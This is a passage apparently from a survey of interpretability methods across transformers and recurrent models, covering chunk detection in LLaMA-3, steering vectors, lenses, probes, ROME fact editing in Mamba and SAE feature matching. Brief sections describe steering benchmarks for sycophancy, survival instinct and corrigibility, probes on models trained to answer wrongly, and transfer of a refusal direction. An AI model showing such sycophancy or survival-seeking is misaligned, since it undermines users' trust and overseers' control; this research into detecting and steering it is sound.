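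Their transfer experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the hidden state. Two identical networks first learned sequences containing the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN. Both then trained on sequences with a new word, ABCDLMN, which joins ABCD to the end of JKLMN. In one network, whenever the input was D, Wu and colleagues replaced the hidden state with the one for J followed by K, so that the network predicted L. This network predicted the new sequence more accurately than the unmodified one. In a later control, replacing only the state helped, but replacing only the input did not. The prediction therefore depends on the hidden state and not just on the current letter.

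It is less clear whether grafting helped the network learn. The old words already contain every transition in ABCDLMN except the one from D to L, which the graft supplies, so grafting can raise accuracy even if the weights never change. A better test would be to stop grafting partway through and see whether the network keeps its lead. In a summary for a wider audience, Wu and colleagues also say that discrete chunking helps avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training. The learning curves for ABCDLMN don't test this claim because they don't measure how well the network still predicts GHI or JKLMN.

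### What training adds

Memory matters more in a sequence that scatters the words AB, ABCD and CDAB among Es. After a D, the next letter is E if the word was ABCD but A if the word is CDAB, so the network has to store whether an AB came before the CD. For similar reasons, a perfect predictor needs two states for each of A, B, C and D.

In the earlier version of the work, Wu and colleagues expected a trained network to distinguish AB as a complete word from AB at the start of ABCD. No network could do that at the B, because both cases look the same up to that point. The later version uses the two kinds of CD as its example instead.

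Over ten runs, trained networks had more distinct states and a larger dictionary of recurring chunks than randomly initialised ones. The trained networks' activity divided into about as many chunks as the sequence had words. The untrained networks' activity was more regular and took fewer chunks to cover.

Recurring activity alone therefore doesn't indicate learning here. The evidence of training in this experiment is the larger number of states, but that number is ambiguous because a network that retains letters for longer will visit more states whether or not they help it predict. Counting only the states that lead to different correct predictions would separate useful context from leftover memory.

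Wu and colleagues also varied how deeply patterns were nested in the data. Starting from the letters A to D, with E as background, they repeatedly joined two existing words to make a new one. Networks trained on deeper vocabularies had more chunks, and longer ones. But if each network state identifies its letter, the same algorithm should find a similar increase when run on the letters themselves. The result confirms that the network's activity follows the sequence, but an untrained network might well produce the same result.

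Network size mattered little. In networks with 12, 24 and 48 units, activity repeated when a word repeated, and unsupervised discovery found similar numbers of chunks in different small networks. Wu and colleagues describe this as consistency across architectures, though the three networks whose activity they plot differ in number of units.

### Words in LLaMA-3

For LLaMA-3-8B, Wu and colleagues recorded the residual stream at each of the 32 layers, plus the token embeddings, which they call layer 0. A plot of 50 units shows similar activity at two occurrences of "cheese", even though the tokenizer had split the word differently, and a different pattern for "ingredient". They used population averaging to fit chunks for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" at the last token of each word. On a second passage, the chunks detected their words with high true positive rates and low false positive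 rates across the layers, and the three chunks remained distinct.

Wu and colleagues point out that results at layer 0 are uninformative, because the model looks up a fixed embedding for each token there. Detectors at later layers have some of the same advantage, since the embedding remains part of the residual stream unless a layer cancels it. A detector for the current word may therefore be picking up little more than the embedding.

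The second passage was also very similar to the first. Wu and colleagues printed both in the earlier version of the work, and both are short essays in praise of cheesecake. The training passage contains "cheese" 14 times as a separate word, "cake" 15 times and "cheesecake" 22 times. The test passage contains them 12, 14 and 21 times, so a single missed "cheese" would lower the true positive rate by eight percentage points. Both passages mention a graham cracker crust, call the combination of cheese and cake "a match made in heaven", and have a sentence that starts "Every bite of cheesecake reminds us". The chunks clearly still work in new sentences, but this test doesn't show whether they would detect cheese in other kinds of text, such as a news report or a shopping list.

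Finding chunks for a remembered or expected word is a harder test, since the current token's embedding doesn't directly identify that word. Wu and colleagues found detectable patterns up to two tokens before and after a word, and the patterns for "cheese" differed depending on whether it was the current word, a remembered one or an expected one. Information about context appeared in later layers. Remembering a word involved fewer units than representing it as the current one, and anticipating it involved fewer still.

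The method itself may account for part of this decline, because it keeps only units that stay close to their mean at every occurrence. At the word "cake", the averaged tokens are nearly identical. One token earlier, they include "chocolate", "vanilla", "carrot" and "and", so more units will vary and be excluded, even if just as many units help predict the word.

Neighbouring words can also reveal which word is expected. In the training passage, 6 of the 15 occurrences of "cake" directly follow "cheese and", as do 4 of the 14 in the test passage. A chunk for "cake comes next" could therefore partly represent an "and" that follows "cheese". To distinguish the two, researchers would need sentences in which "cheese and" is followed by another word, and sentences in which the model expects "cake" for a different reason.

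### Frequent words

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with the 100 most frequent words in English. They fitted the chunks on an essay about human connection and tested them on an essay about making choices, a bigger change of topic than in the cheesecake test. Prepositions generally had worse chunks than words with a specific meaning. The suggested cause is that one word can have several states, as Wu and colleagues saw in the small networks, but they did not check this by dividing the prepositions by context.

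Some of the results may also depend on how often a word occurs in the training essay. The essay as Wu and colleagues printed it never uses "he", "she", "his" or "her", which rank high on most frequency lists. Population averaging can't define a chunk for a word that never occurs. If a word occurs once, the mean is that single occurrence and the permitted deviation is zero, so above layer 0 the chunk would match almost no new instances. An average over 100 words therefore depends on both the quality of the model's representations and the number of examples.

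A low false positive rate can also be misleading for rare words. If a word makes up 1 percent of the tokens, a chunk with a perfect true positive rate and a 1 percent false positive rate would produce about as many false positives as true positives.

### A population against a single SAE feature

Wu and colleagues also compared their chunks with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for LLaMA-3 from the research group EleutherAI. For each word, they took the SAE's most active dictionary entries, or latents, chose activation thresholds on the training text and applied them to the test text. Overall, the chunks predicted the words better than individual latents did. On their slides, they described this as a comparison with "the best SAE latents".

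The chunks had two advantages in this comparison. Wu and colleagues fitted them to labelled examples of the word they were meant to detect, whereas the sparse autoencoder (SAE) learned its dictionary from other text, without labels. A chunk can also draw on any of the 4,096 units, while each alternative was a single number. An SAE might well divide "cheese" among several dictionary entries, for example one for food and another for a particular token, and a classifier that combined them could do much better than the best entry alone.

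The comparison is still useful in practice to someone who needs a detector for a known word, because a chunk takes a few lines of code and one labelled passage. But it can't settle whether LLaMA-3 stores words as balls or as sums of directions. The obvious test for that question is to compare chunks with a linear probe or a difference-of-means direction, fitted to the same tokens and tested on the same passage.

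### Stories that follow a script

The most abstract concept in the study is a story pattern. In a typical story, someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, goes somewhere to eat it and reacts. Wu and colleagues fitted a chunk to the activity at the ends of sentences, using 20 stories that follow this pattern and 13 that do not. When they tested it on new stories, the chunk was active in the 18 with the pattern and not in the 15 without it. Wu and colleagues conclude that population averaging captures narrative structure beyond words and syntax.

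The examples on their slides allow a simpler explanation. In one story with the schema, the narrator goes to a bakery, buys a muffin, walks to a park, takes a bite and smiles. In another, the narrator goes to a coffee shop and orders a latte. In the controls, someone eats a burrito brought from home and someone microwaves leftovers. Unlike the controls, both stories with the schema start with "I went to the" and contain a purchase. If the other stories are similar, a chunk for buying food, or even for having read a word such as "bought" or "ordered", would pass the test. A harder control would put the same events in a different order, for example by having the narrator smile, eat the muffin in the park, and then go to the bakery to pay for it.

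The sample is also small. Even if the chunk detected all 18 test stories that contain the schema, a true detection rate of 85 percent would still be compatible with that result at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The test also covered many layers, which makes it more likely that at least one would score well by chance.

Still, unlike the word experiments, this one tests whether a chunk can capture information from earlier in the text. The full stop at the end of a sentence has the same embedding in every story, so whatever distinguishes the two groups at that token must have come from earlier text through attention. The chunk detects this difference, but without the missing controls, we can't tell how much of it reflects the order of events and how much reflects the words used to describe them.

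### Grafting and freezing in LLaMA-3

Wu and colleagues then overwrote part of LLaMA-3's activity at a chosen token of the prompt, setting the units in a word's chunk to their stored mean values. In an example from their slides, the prompt is "Hello, how are you doing?" Without intervention, the model introduces itself as a law student who also loves art. With the chunk for "cake", it writes about what comes to mind on hearing the word, and with the chunk for "cheese", it writes about cheese. They report that this grafting works for many concepts and types of prompt, based on a test with N = 100.

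The intervention shows that the overwritten activity can steer the text, but not how much of the effect depends on the chunk. If the chunk covers most of the units, grafting it is much like inserting the word "cake" into the prompt at that point, so the model would be expected to write about cake. Copying the complete activity vector from one real occurrence of "cake" might work just as well. The selection of units would matter if setting the chunk's units to their values for "cake" had a strong effect and doing the same with an equal number of other units had little.

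For the opposite test, which they call freezing, Wu and colleagues set the chunk's units to zero and used prompts designed to elicit the word. They found that this can make the model avoid the word. Zero is a drastic choice because any point outside the chunk's ball could correspond to the absence of the concept. Zeroing units that have nearly the same value on every token could also disturb the model's output overall. It would help to know whether the model still uses "cake" when only "cheese" is frozen, and whether its text remains fluent.

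Grafting also works differently in the two kinds of network. In the small recurrent network, it replaces everything the network has retained about the past, and the experimenter can name the exact letter that should come next. In LLaMA-3, it changes only part of one vector at one token, and the rest of the prompt still influences the output through attention. Success is also defined less precisely, since a text about cake can begin in many ways. The LLaMA-3 result is in one respect more striking, however, because the graft changed the subject of the text even though the model still had access to other information.

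### An unlabelled dictionary from *Emma*

For all the LLaMA-3 results so far, Wu and colleagues had to name the concept first, but they also learned dictionaries from *Emma* without naming any concepts. In the early layers, tokens of a similar type, such as commas or adjectives, tended to share dictionary entries. In later layers, these tokens spread over different entries.

To interpret the entries, Wu and colleagues ran an automatic part-of-speech tagger on the first 5,000 words and looked for the entry that correlated best with each tag. Some tags, such as possessive nouns, had an entry almost exclusive to them, and others had entries that correlated strongly with them. The correlations peaked in the early layers and persisted in the later ones. Earlier studies of the transformer BERT had also found this kind of grammatical information in lower layers.

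Part of the difference between tags may come from how many words share a tag. Suppose an entry counts as present only on the tokens assigned to it. If it covers $m$ tokens, all with the same tag, and the tag occurs $n$ times in a much longer text, their correlation is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$. An entry that covered only 10 tokens, all of them nouns, in a text with 700 nouns would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the noun tag. The possessive ending "'s", by contrast, has its own tag in the system that Wu and colleagues used, and a single entry can cover nearly every instance. Such an entry may simply represent a token. A grammatical category such as "noun" could be spread over hundreds of entries, and a search for the single best entry would then miss it.

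Wu and colleagues could check the same method in the small networks because they knew which pattern the sequences contained. Unsupervised discovery found recurring activity for the pattern in sequences with repeated ABCDs, as discrete chunking did. For *Emma*, there is no known set of patterns to check against. Part-of-speech tags are one possible description of the text, so an entry that matches none of them could be noise or a pattern that linguists haven't named.

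### Three smaller language models

Of the three methods, Wu and colleagues applied only population averaging to several language model architectures. They used T5-small, a transformer in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output, and two recurrent language models, RWKV-4-169M and Mamba-130M. They first fitted chunks for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" in each model, then repeated the test with the 100 frequent words. They report that the chunks reliably detected words, including remembered and upcoming ones, in all the models, and that the method "yields consistent results across architectures".

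The results for upcoming words have a different meaning in T5, because its encoder lets every token attend to those on both sides. If T5 receives a whole passage at once, activity at the token before "cheese" can encode that word because it is already in the input. LLaMA-3, RWKV and Mamba have to predict it from the preceding text. The results are comparable only if T5, like LLaMA-3 in these experiments, receives no text beyond the current token.

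In Mamba, the chunks come from the residual stream, not the recurrent state, so a chunk for a remembered word doesn't show how the memory stores that word. Using the residual stream makes Mamba easier to compare with LLaMA-3, which also has one, but harder to compare with the 12-unit network, whose hidden state is its memory.

The models also differ in more than architecture. LLaMA-3-8B has about 60 times as many parameters as Mamba-130M, and it learned from different text with a different tokenizer. If one model had scored much worse than another, it would have been unclear which of these differences was responsible. Similar scores are also hard to interpret, because a weakness in one respect can offset a strength in another. The error bars on the average scores reflect only variation among the 100 words, not how the scores might change with another passage or another training run of the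 same model.

### What is consistent across the networks

Wu and colleagues have good evidence that population averaging can detect words in language models with attention and in those with recurrence. Showing that both kinds of model have the same concepts would need a further comparison, because the method can detect "cheese" equally well in two models for different reasons. One model might have a state for dairy products, and the other a state for the exact letters of the word. Both would score highly on an essay about cheesecake, since the dairy state would rarely produce false positives in a text that doesn't mention butter.

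Comparing the models' errors would be more informative than comparing their accuracies. Researchers could run both models on the same varied text and check whether their "cheese" chunks respond to the same other words. If both responded to "brie" and "cheddar", that would suggest a shared concept of cheese, whereas "cheesy" and "cheesed" would suggest a shared spelling. Wu and colleagues compared accuracies and did not match chunks between models in this way.

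The step from the 12-unit network to LLaMA-3 is longer still, because even the shared method differs between them:

| | 12-unit network | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the data | Chosen by the researchers | Only partly known |
| Possible states | About 244 million strings at five levels per unit, of which the sample table contains 16 | Too many to list |
| Activity averaged | All units, over the four letters of ABCD | A subset of units, at one token |
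| What grafting replaces | The network's whole memory | Part of the residual stream at one token |
| Predicted effect | A particular next letter | Text about a topic |

Population averaging produces a path through four states in the small network, but a ball around a single state in LLaMA-3. A path could also exist in LLaMA-3, such as one across the words of a fixed phrase, but the LLaMA-3 experiments did not test for one. The small network has no counterpart to "cheese" because its letters have no meaning beyond their place in a sequence. A state for B can only reflect which letter the network has just read and which letters usually come before and after it.

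The closest parallel between the small networks and LLaMA-3 is in how they handle context. In the small networks, training added states that separated identical letters with different continuations. In LLaMA-3, chunks were less accurate for prepositions and in later layers. Both results would follow if training on prediction leads networks to split a letter or word into several states when what comes next also depends on context. The evidence is less direct in LLaMA-3, where noise or a lack of examples could also have lowered accuracy. Fitting separate chunks to "in" before a place and "in" before a time would test this explanation directly, and the same experiment would work in Mamba.

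## Steering vectors, lenses and probes in recurrent language models

Many of the best-known interpretability methods were developed on transformers. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues applied three of them to Mamba and RWKV with as few changes as possible. These were linear probes, the tuned lens and steering, which adds a vector to a model's activity to change its output. This early test covered models with at most about 7 billion parameters and did not include hybrids. Later work has extended the results and complicated some of them.

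### Steering with a difference of means

The steering method starts from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows a certain behaviour and the other ends with the other letter. The steering vector for layer $\ell$ is the difference-of-means direction described earlier,

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \neg z]$$

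where $h_\ell$ is the residual vector at the answer letter and $z$ means that the answer shows the behaviour. On new questions, the researcher adds $m\,v_\ell$ to the residual stream, with a multiplier $m$ usually between −3 and 3, and measures how much the probability of the behaviour changes. The questions covered seven behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy and survival instinct. One question on corrigibility asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang.

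Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B are a good pair to compare because they are similar in size and had the same training text and chat training. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. It hardly changed sycophancy in either model. In the larger pair, steering affected Llama-2-7B more than RWKV-v5 7B, but the effects on Llama did not rise steadily with the steering multiplier, and the effects on RWKV were more consistent across layers.

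These sizes are only roughly comparable. Paulo and colleagues did not scale the vectors to a common length, because typical activity differs so much between models that equal lengths would not have equal effects. A multiplier of 2 therefore doesn't represent the same strength of steering in Mamba as in BTLM. For each multiplier, they also reported the layer with the strongest effect, and the largest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the typical one. A gap of 0.05 between two such maxima, for two different behaviours, is weak evidence of which architecture is easier to steer.

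*Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes steering vectors in LSTM language models as well as transformers, so the basic method doesn't depend on attention or a particular kind of layer. An optimiser searches for a vector that makes the model produce a given sentence word for word. In the transformer, subtracting the mean vector for negative Yelp reviews from the mean for positive ones gives a vector that steers the sentiment of new text.

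In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use "steering" to mean multiplying selected activations by a constant. They report an average gain of 8.27 percent across seven models and six benchmarks. In Mamba-130M their procedure selected 668 of 768 candidate subspaces, so the intervention is closer to scaling a whole layer's activations than to adding a concept.

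### Steering through the recurrent state

Recurrent language models can also be steered through their recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference of means for the state and added it there, which also changed the models' answers. Using both vectors at once usually had a slightly larger effect than using one, but always a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, adding the state vector slightly weakened the response.

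Adding a vector to the residual stream and adding one to the recurrent state seem to have overlapping effects, which fits how a Mamba layer works. Each layer computes what it writes into its recurrent state from the residual stream, so a vector added to the residual stream also changes the states of the layers above. It may therefore already produce part of the state vector's effect.

Probabilities also can't exceed 1, so two interventions can gain less together than the sum of their separate gains even if their effects don't overlap. Suppose each intervention alone raises a probability from 0.80 to 0.95. If their effects on the logits added up perfectly, the two together would raise it to about 0.99, a gain of 0.19, while the separate gains sum to 0.30. If each instead raised it from 0.50 to 0.65, the combined gain would be 0.28, close to the sum. Separating overlap from this ceiling effect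 would require comparing logits.

State steering has a practical advantage in longer texts because the recurrent state carries a single change forward, whereas activation steering adds its vector at every token the model generates. In one example, Paulo and colleagues asked RWKV for a story about dogs. At the last token before the response, they added half the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English" to the model's state. The model wrote a story in French about a dog. They show a handful of such stories but give no success rate.

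Later experiments make the relation between the two sites less tidy. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, replaced one concept with another in 90 questions that need an intermediate step. If the intermediate concept is Brazil and the edit changes it to Mexico, for example, the answer to a question about the country's language should become Spanish. With $a$ as the direction for the old concept and $b$ for the new one, both of length 1, they compared several edits, including

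$$x + (x \cdot a)(b - a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x + \lvert x \cdot a \rvert\,(b - a)$$

The second edit always pushes from $a$ towards $b$, even when the activity along $a$ is negative. In Mamba-3, the first edit produced the requested answer 3 times when applied to the residual stream, 12 times when applied to the state and 14 times when applied to both, which is nearly the sum of the separate successes. The second edit succeeded 16 times when applied to the state alone and never when applied to both. Whether the two sites reinforce each other or interfere therefore depends on the edit.

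The second edit often failed by making the model output the new concept itself. For example, when a question asks for a scientist's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the right answer is "Isaac", but a typical failure is "Newton". When the task was only to name a member of a category, the same edit, applied to both sites in Mamba-2, brought the target into the top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials. Making a concept more likely as output is evidently much easier than getting the model to reason from it.

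Copying activity from another prompt can work better than adding an average. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B a list of pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one word. At the final token, they replaced the output of one block of three recurrent layers with its output from a prompt that differed only in which word it asked about, so the swap changed little else. The model then gave the other word's value in 99 percent of cases. Transplanting the block's recurrent state also redirected the answer.

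### The tuned lens

The tuned lens builds on a simpler method, the logit lens. In a model with residual blocks, the final residual vector is the vector at layer $\ell$ plus everything that later layers add. The logit lens leaves out those later additions and decodes the intermediate vector as if it were the final one:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns it into next-token scores. Intermediate layers may use somewhat different coordinates from the last one, so the tuned lens first applies a learned correction:

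$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the decoded prediction close to the model's final prediction. The formula doesn't involve attention, and residual blocks are enough because they make an intermediate vector an early approximation of the final one.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4 3B, and compared them with lenses for Pythia. All these models were trained on the same dataset, the Pile. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

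In Mamba's early layers, unlike those of the other models, the lenses decoded the current token instead of the next one. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn final vectors into scores. Before the first layer, the residual vector for a token $x$ is its embedding $e_x$, and the logit lens gives each token $v$ a score of roughly $e_v \cdot e_x$. If the embeddings have similar lengths, the highest score goes to $x$ itself. A model with two separate matrices has no such bias. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the shared matrix is also why Mamba's tuned lens did worse than the other models' tuned lenses at the same relative depth. But $A_\ell$ could in principle learn to turn the current token's vector into a prediction of the next token, so the shared matrix may not be the full explanation.

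The tuned lens covers only the residual stream. Wang and Reid also decoded the recurrent state, with a Jacobian lens. Instead of training a correction, this method measures how small changes in a vector affect the final residual vectors, averages the result over 1,000 prompts and uses the average as a linear map:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \sum_u z_u}{\partial s_\ell}\right]$$

Here $s_\ell$ is the recurrent state of layer $\ell$ and $z_u$ is the final residual vector at token $u$. Replacing $s_\ell$ with $h_\ell$ gives the version for the residual stream. The researchers tested whether the lenses could recover known intermediate concepts. A score of 1 means that the concept always ranked first in at least one layer, and a score of 0 means that it never reached the top 100.

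| Task | Mamba-2: tuned lens | Mamba-2: Jacobian, residual | Mamba-2: Jacobian, state | Pythia: tuned lens | Pythia: Jacobian, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Translation | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Order of operations | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Poetry | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Association | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
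| Typo correction | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

In Mamba-2, the recurrent state gave the best score on every task. On the residual stream, the Jacobian lens beat the tuned lens on all six tasks in Pythia but on only three in Mamba-2. The ranking of methods on a transformer may therefore not hold for a recurrent model, even if every method runs on both.

A lens on the residual stream can miss a concept that a lens on the recurrent state finds. One prompt was about what lies across the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle stands. In one layer of Mamba-2, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer during the words "its northern border", then returned at the final token. The state lens can also miss concepts. In a question about the emerald as a birthstone,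 "May" appeared in the residual stream but never in the top 100 of the state lens.

### Probes on models trained to answer wrongly

The experiment with Alice and Bob covered eleven tasks, such as sentiment, authorship and addition. Paulo and colleagues trained the probes on easy questions in Alice's context and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. They name seven probing methods and report results for six:

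| Method | Uses labels | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | No | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering (CRC) | No | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| CCS, trained on all contexts | No | 0.54 | 0.54 |
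| CRC, trained on all contexts | No | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The paper's summary table gives 0.52 for BTLM with logistic regression on contrast pairs, but that is the result for the number-squaring task alone. The average across all eleven tasks is 0.71.

A contrast pair consists of one question with each of its two possible answers. CCS looks for a direction that gives the two versions opposite scores, without being told which answer is correct. When it was trained on Alice's and Bob's contexts together, its performance fell almost to chance in both models. This is probably because a direction for what Bob would answer also gives the two versions opposite scores, and CCS has no way to distinguish it from the direction for truth.

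Mamba and BTLM have similar averages, but their results on individual tasks often differ. On science questions, the difference-in-means probe scored 0.91 in Mamba and 0.67 in BTLM. On multiplication, logistic regression scored 0.83 in Mamba and 0.48 in BTLM. On modular addition and squaring, nearly every probe was close to chance in both models.

These probes read the residual stream, and results for the recurrent state are mixed. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) trained probes on Mamba's flattened state to recover a person's profession from earlier in the text. The probes did better, and succeeded in earlier layers, in the version of the task on which the model itself was more accurate. But *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a negative result for summaries of text taken from a frozen Mamba-130M. The model's token outputs pointed in very similar directions, and one way of using the raw state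 made the representations collapse completely.

### Locating and editing facts

Facts are a harder test because a method must find where the model retrieves them. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B. They ran a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", ran it again with Pelé as the subject, and then copied single activity vectors from the first run into the second. If $p$, $p^*$ and $p^*_{\text{patched}}$ are the probabilities of "basketball" in the first, second and patched runs, the effect of a vector is

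$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p^*_{\text{patched}} - p^*}{p - p^*}$$

Across 400 facts, two places in Mamba mattered most: the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in transformers. But in Pythia, a transformer, the MLP outputs matter only at the first place, while no component of Mamba is specialised in that way.

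To change a fact, they used ROME, a method that edits one weight matrix $W$. It finds the input $k$ that the matrix receives at the subject's last token and an output $v$ that would make the model give the new answer, then adds a matrix $\Delta$ of rank one so that $(W + \Delta)k \approx v$. The simplest such matrix is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{\lVert k \rVert^2}$$

which leaves the output unchanged for every input at right angles to $k$. In transformers, ROME edits an MLP matrix, which Mamba lacks, so Sharma and colleagues tried three other matrices in every layer, on 2,000 facts. All three could work in early to middle layers. The best was $W_o$, which produces the layer's addition to the residual stream. An edit counted as effective if the new answer became more probable than the old one, even if a third answer was more probable than both. The overall score also required the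 edit to survive rephrasing and to leave related facts alone.

They also replaced part of each model's computation with a linear map from the subject's vector to the answer, estimated from five examples. The map retrieved more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. In both models, it failed for relations with many possible answers.

Attention knockout, which blocks a head from moving information between two chosen tokens, transferred only in part. Sharma and colleagues could stop a token from influencing all later tokens, but not just one of them. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) gets closer by writing out the recurrence. If $s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t c_t$ and the layer reads out $C_t s_t$, then token $j$ contributes to token $t$ with the weight

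$$M_{tj} = C_t A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1} B_j$$

Setting this weight to zero cuts the connection through the recurrence, much like removing one attention weight, but leaves the separate path through the short convolution intact.

Sharma and colleagues speculate that the shared pattern arises because both models read text in order. Whatever its architecture, such a model can't recognise the subject until it reaches the end of the name. That would explain why both models retrieve facts at the same token, but they could still represent those facts differently.

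### Whether the directions correspond

Paulo and colleagues showed that several concepts are readable in recurrent models. But they fitted the steering vectors, lenses and probes separately for each model, so their results don't show whether the direction for hallucination in Mamba corresponds to the one in BTLM. Similar steering effects don't establish a correspondence, since two unrelated directions could raise the same probability.

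Even within one model, a vector that steers successfully may not be the direction the model normally uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) located a subspace holding a variable that a model used in its computation. Directly editing that subspace produced the intended next step in 80 percent of cases. A steering vector did so in 64 percent of new examples, but its change was more than twice as large and mostly outside the subspace.

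A direct test of correspondence is to fit a map between two models' activity on the same prompts, use it to transfer a direction from one model to the other, and check whether the direction still works. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, did this for the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. They found that a rotation transfers it from transformers to Falcon-Mamba and the hybrid Zamba2, and more weakly to RWKV-6, if they estimate the direction from what a block adds to the residual stream rather than from the accumulated sum.

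## Matching sparse features between architectures

Bosco and Srinivasan could transfer a direction from one model to another because they had already chosen a concept, the refusal of harmful requests. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a wider comparison because they turn each model's activity into hundreds of thousands of features without any labels. Researchers must then match the features of one model to those of the other. Wang and colleagues paired features by the tokens on which they are active, because the features' order in the dictionary is arbitrary and their directions lie in unrelated coordinates.

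### Pairing features by their activity

Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M suit this method well because they share their training text and tokenizer, so every token of a text has a vector in both models. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, because each Mamba layer uses a single block for the functions that a transformer layer splits between attention and an MLP.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 24,576 entries on the residual stream after every layer. This gave them 294,912 features for Pythia and 589,824 for Mamba. They recorded how strongly each feature was active on each of a million tokens. Let $v_i$ be the list of a million strengths for Pythia feature $i$, and $u_j$ the list for Mamba feature $j$. The score of the Pythia feature is

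$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i - \bar v_i)(u_j - \bar u_j)\big]}{\sigma(v_i)\,\sigma(u_j)}$$

where the bars mark averages over the tokens and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The fraction is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two features rise and fall together in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. The maximum runs over all the features in all of Mamba's layers.

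Suppose the text has only eight tokens and Mamba has only three features:

| | He | lived | in | Rome | in | 1990 | , | alone | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: "in", mainly before a place | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Mamba A: "in" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Mamba B: phrases about places | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Mamba C: names of cities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.18 |

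The Pythia feature averages 0.625 and Mamba A averages 0.5, and the products of their deviations add up to 7.5. The squared deviations add up to 13.875 for the Pythia feature and 6 for A, so the correlation is $7.5/\sqrt{13.875 \times 6} = 0.82$. This is the highest of the three correlations, so A becomes the Pythia feature's partner, with this correlation as the score.

This method gives every Pythia feature a partner, however poor the match, and several features can share a partner. The score depends on both where the features are active and how strongly. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti et al., 2026) measures only how much the sets of tokens on which the features are active overlap.

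### How close the matches are

The best of 589,824 correlations will be above zero even if two models have nothing in common. Wang and colleagues measured this baseline by replacing Mamba's SAEs with random ones of the same size and sparsity, and the average score stayed below about 0.2. With the real SAEs, the average was 0.68 on text from the SlimPajama dataset. More than 55 percent of Pythia's features scored over 0.7, and more than a quarter scored over 0.95.

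Individual neurons match far less well than the SAE features. The average best correlation between Pythia's MLP neurons and the nearest equivalent units in Mamba was 0.29, and fewer than 15 percent of the neurons exceeded 0.4. The earlier conclusion of almost no similarity came from the preprint by Wang and colleagues. The published version adds a random baseline for neurons, which is only 0.08, so the neurons match better than chance.

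Two further comparisons show how high the score could reasonably be. The second Pythia in the seed baseline has different initial weights and a different order of training data. Wang and colleagues also trained a second set of SAEs on the original Pythia, so that only the SAEs differed. They then repeated all three comparisons with other texts and other kinds of SAE:

| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia seeds | Two sets of SAEs, same Pythia |
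|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama (main result) | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Half the sparsity penalty | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| Double the sparsity penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 |
| Double the dictionary size | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| SAEs that keep the $k$ largest strengths | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |

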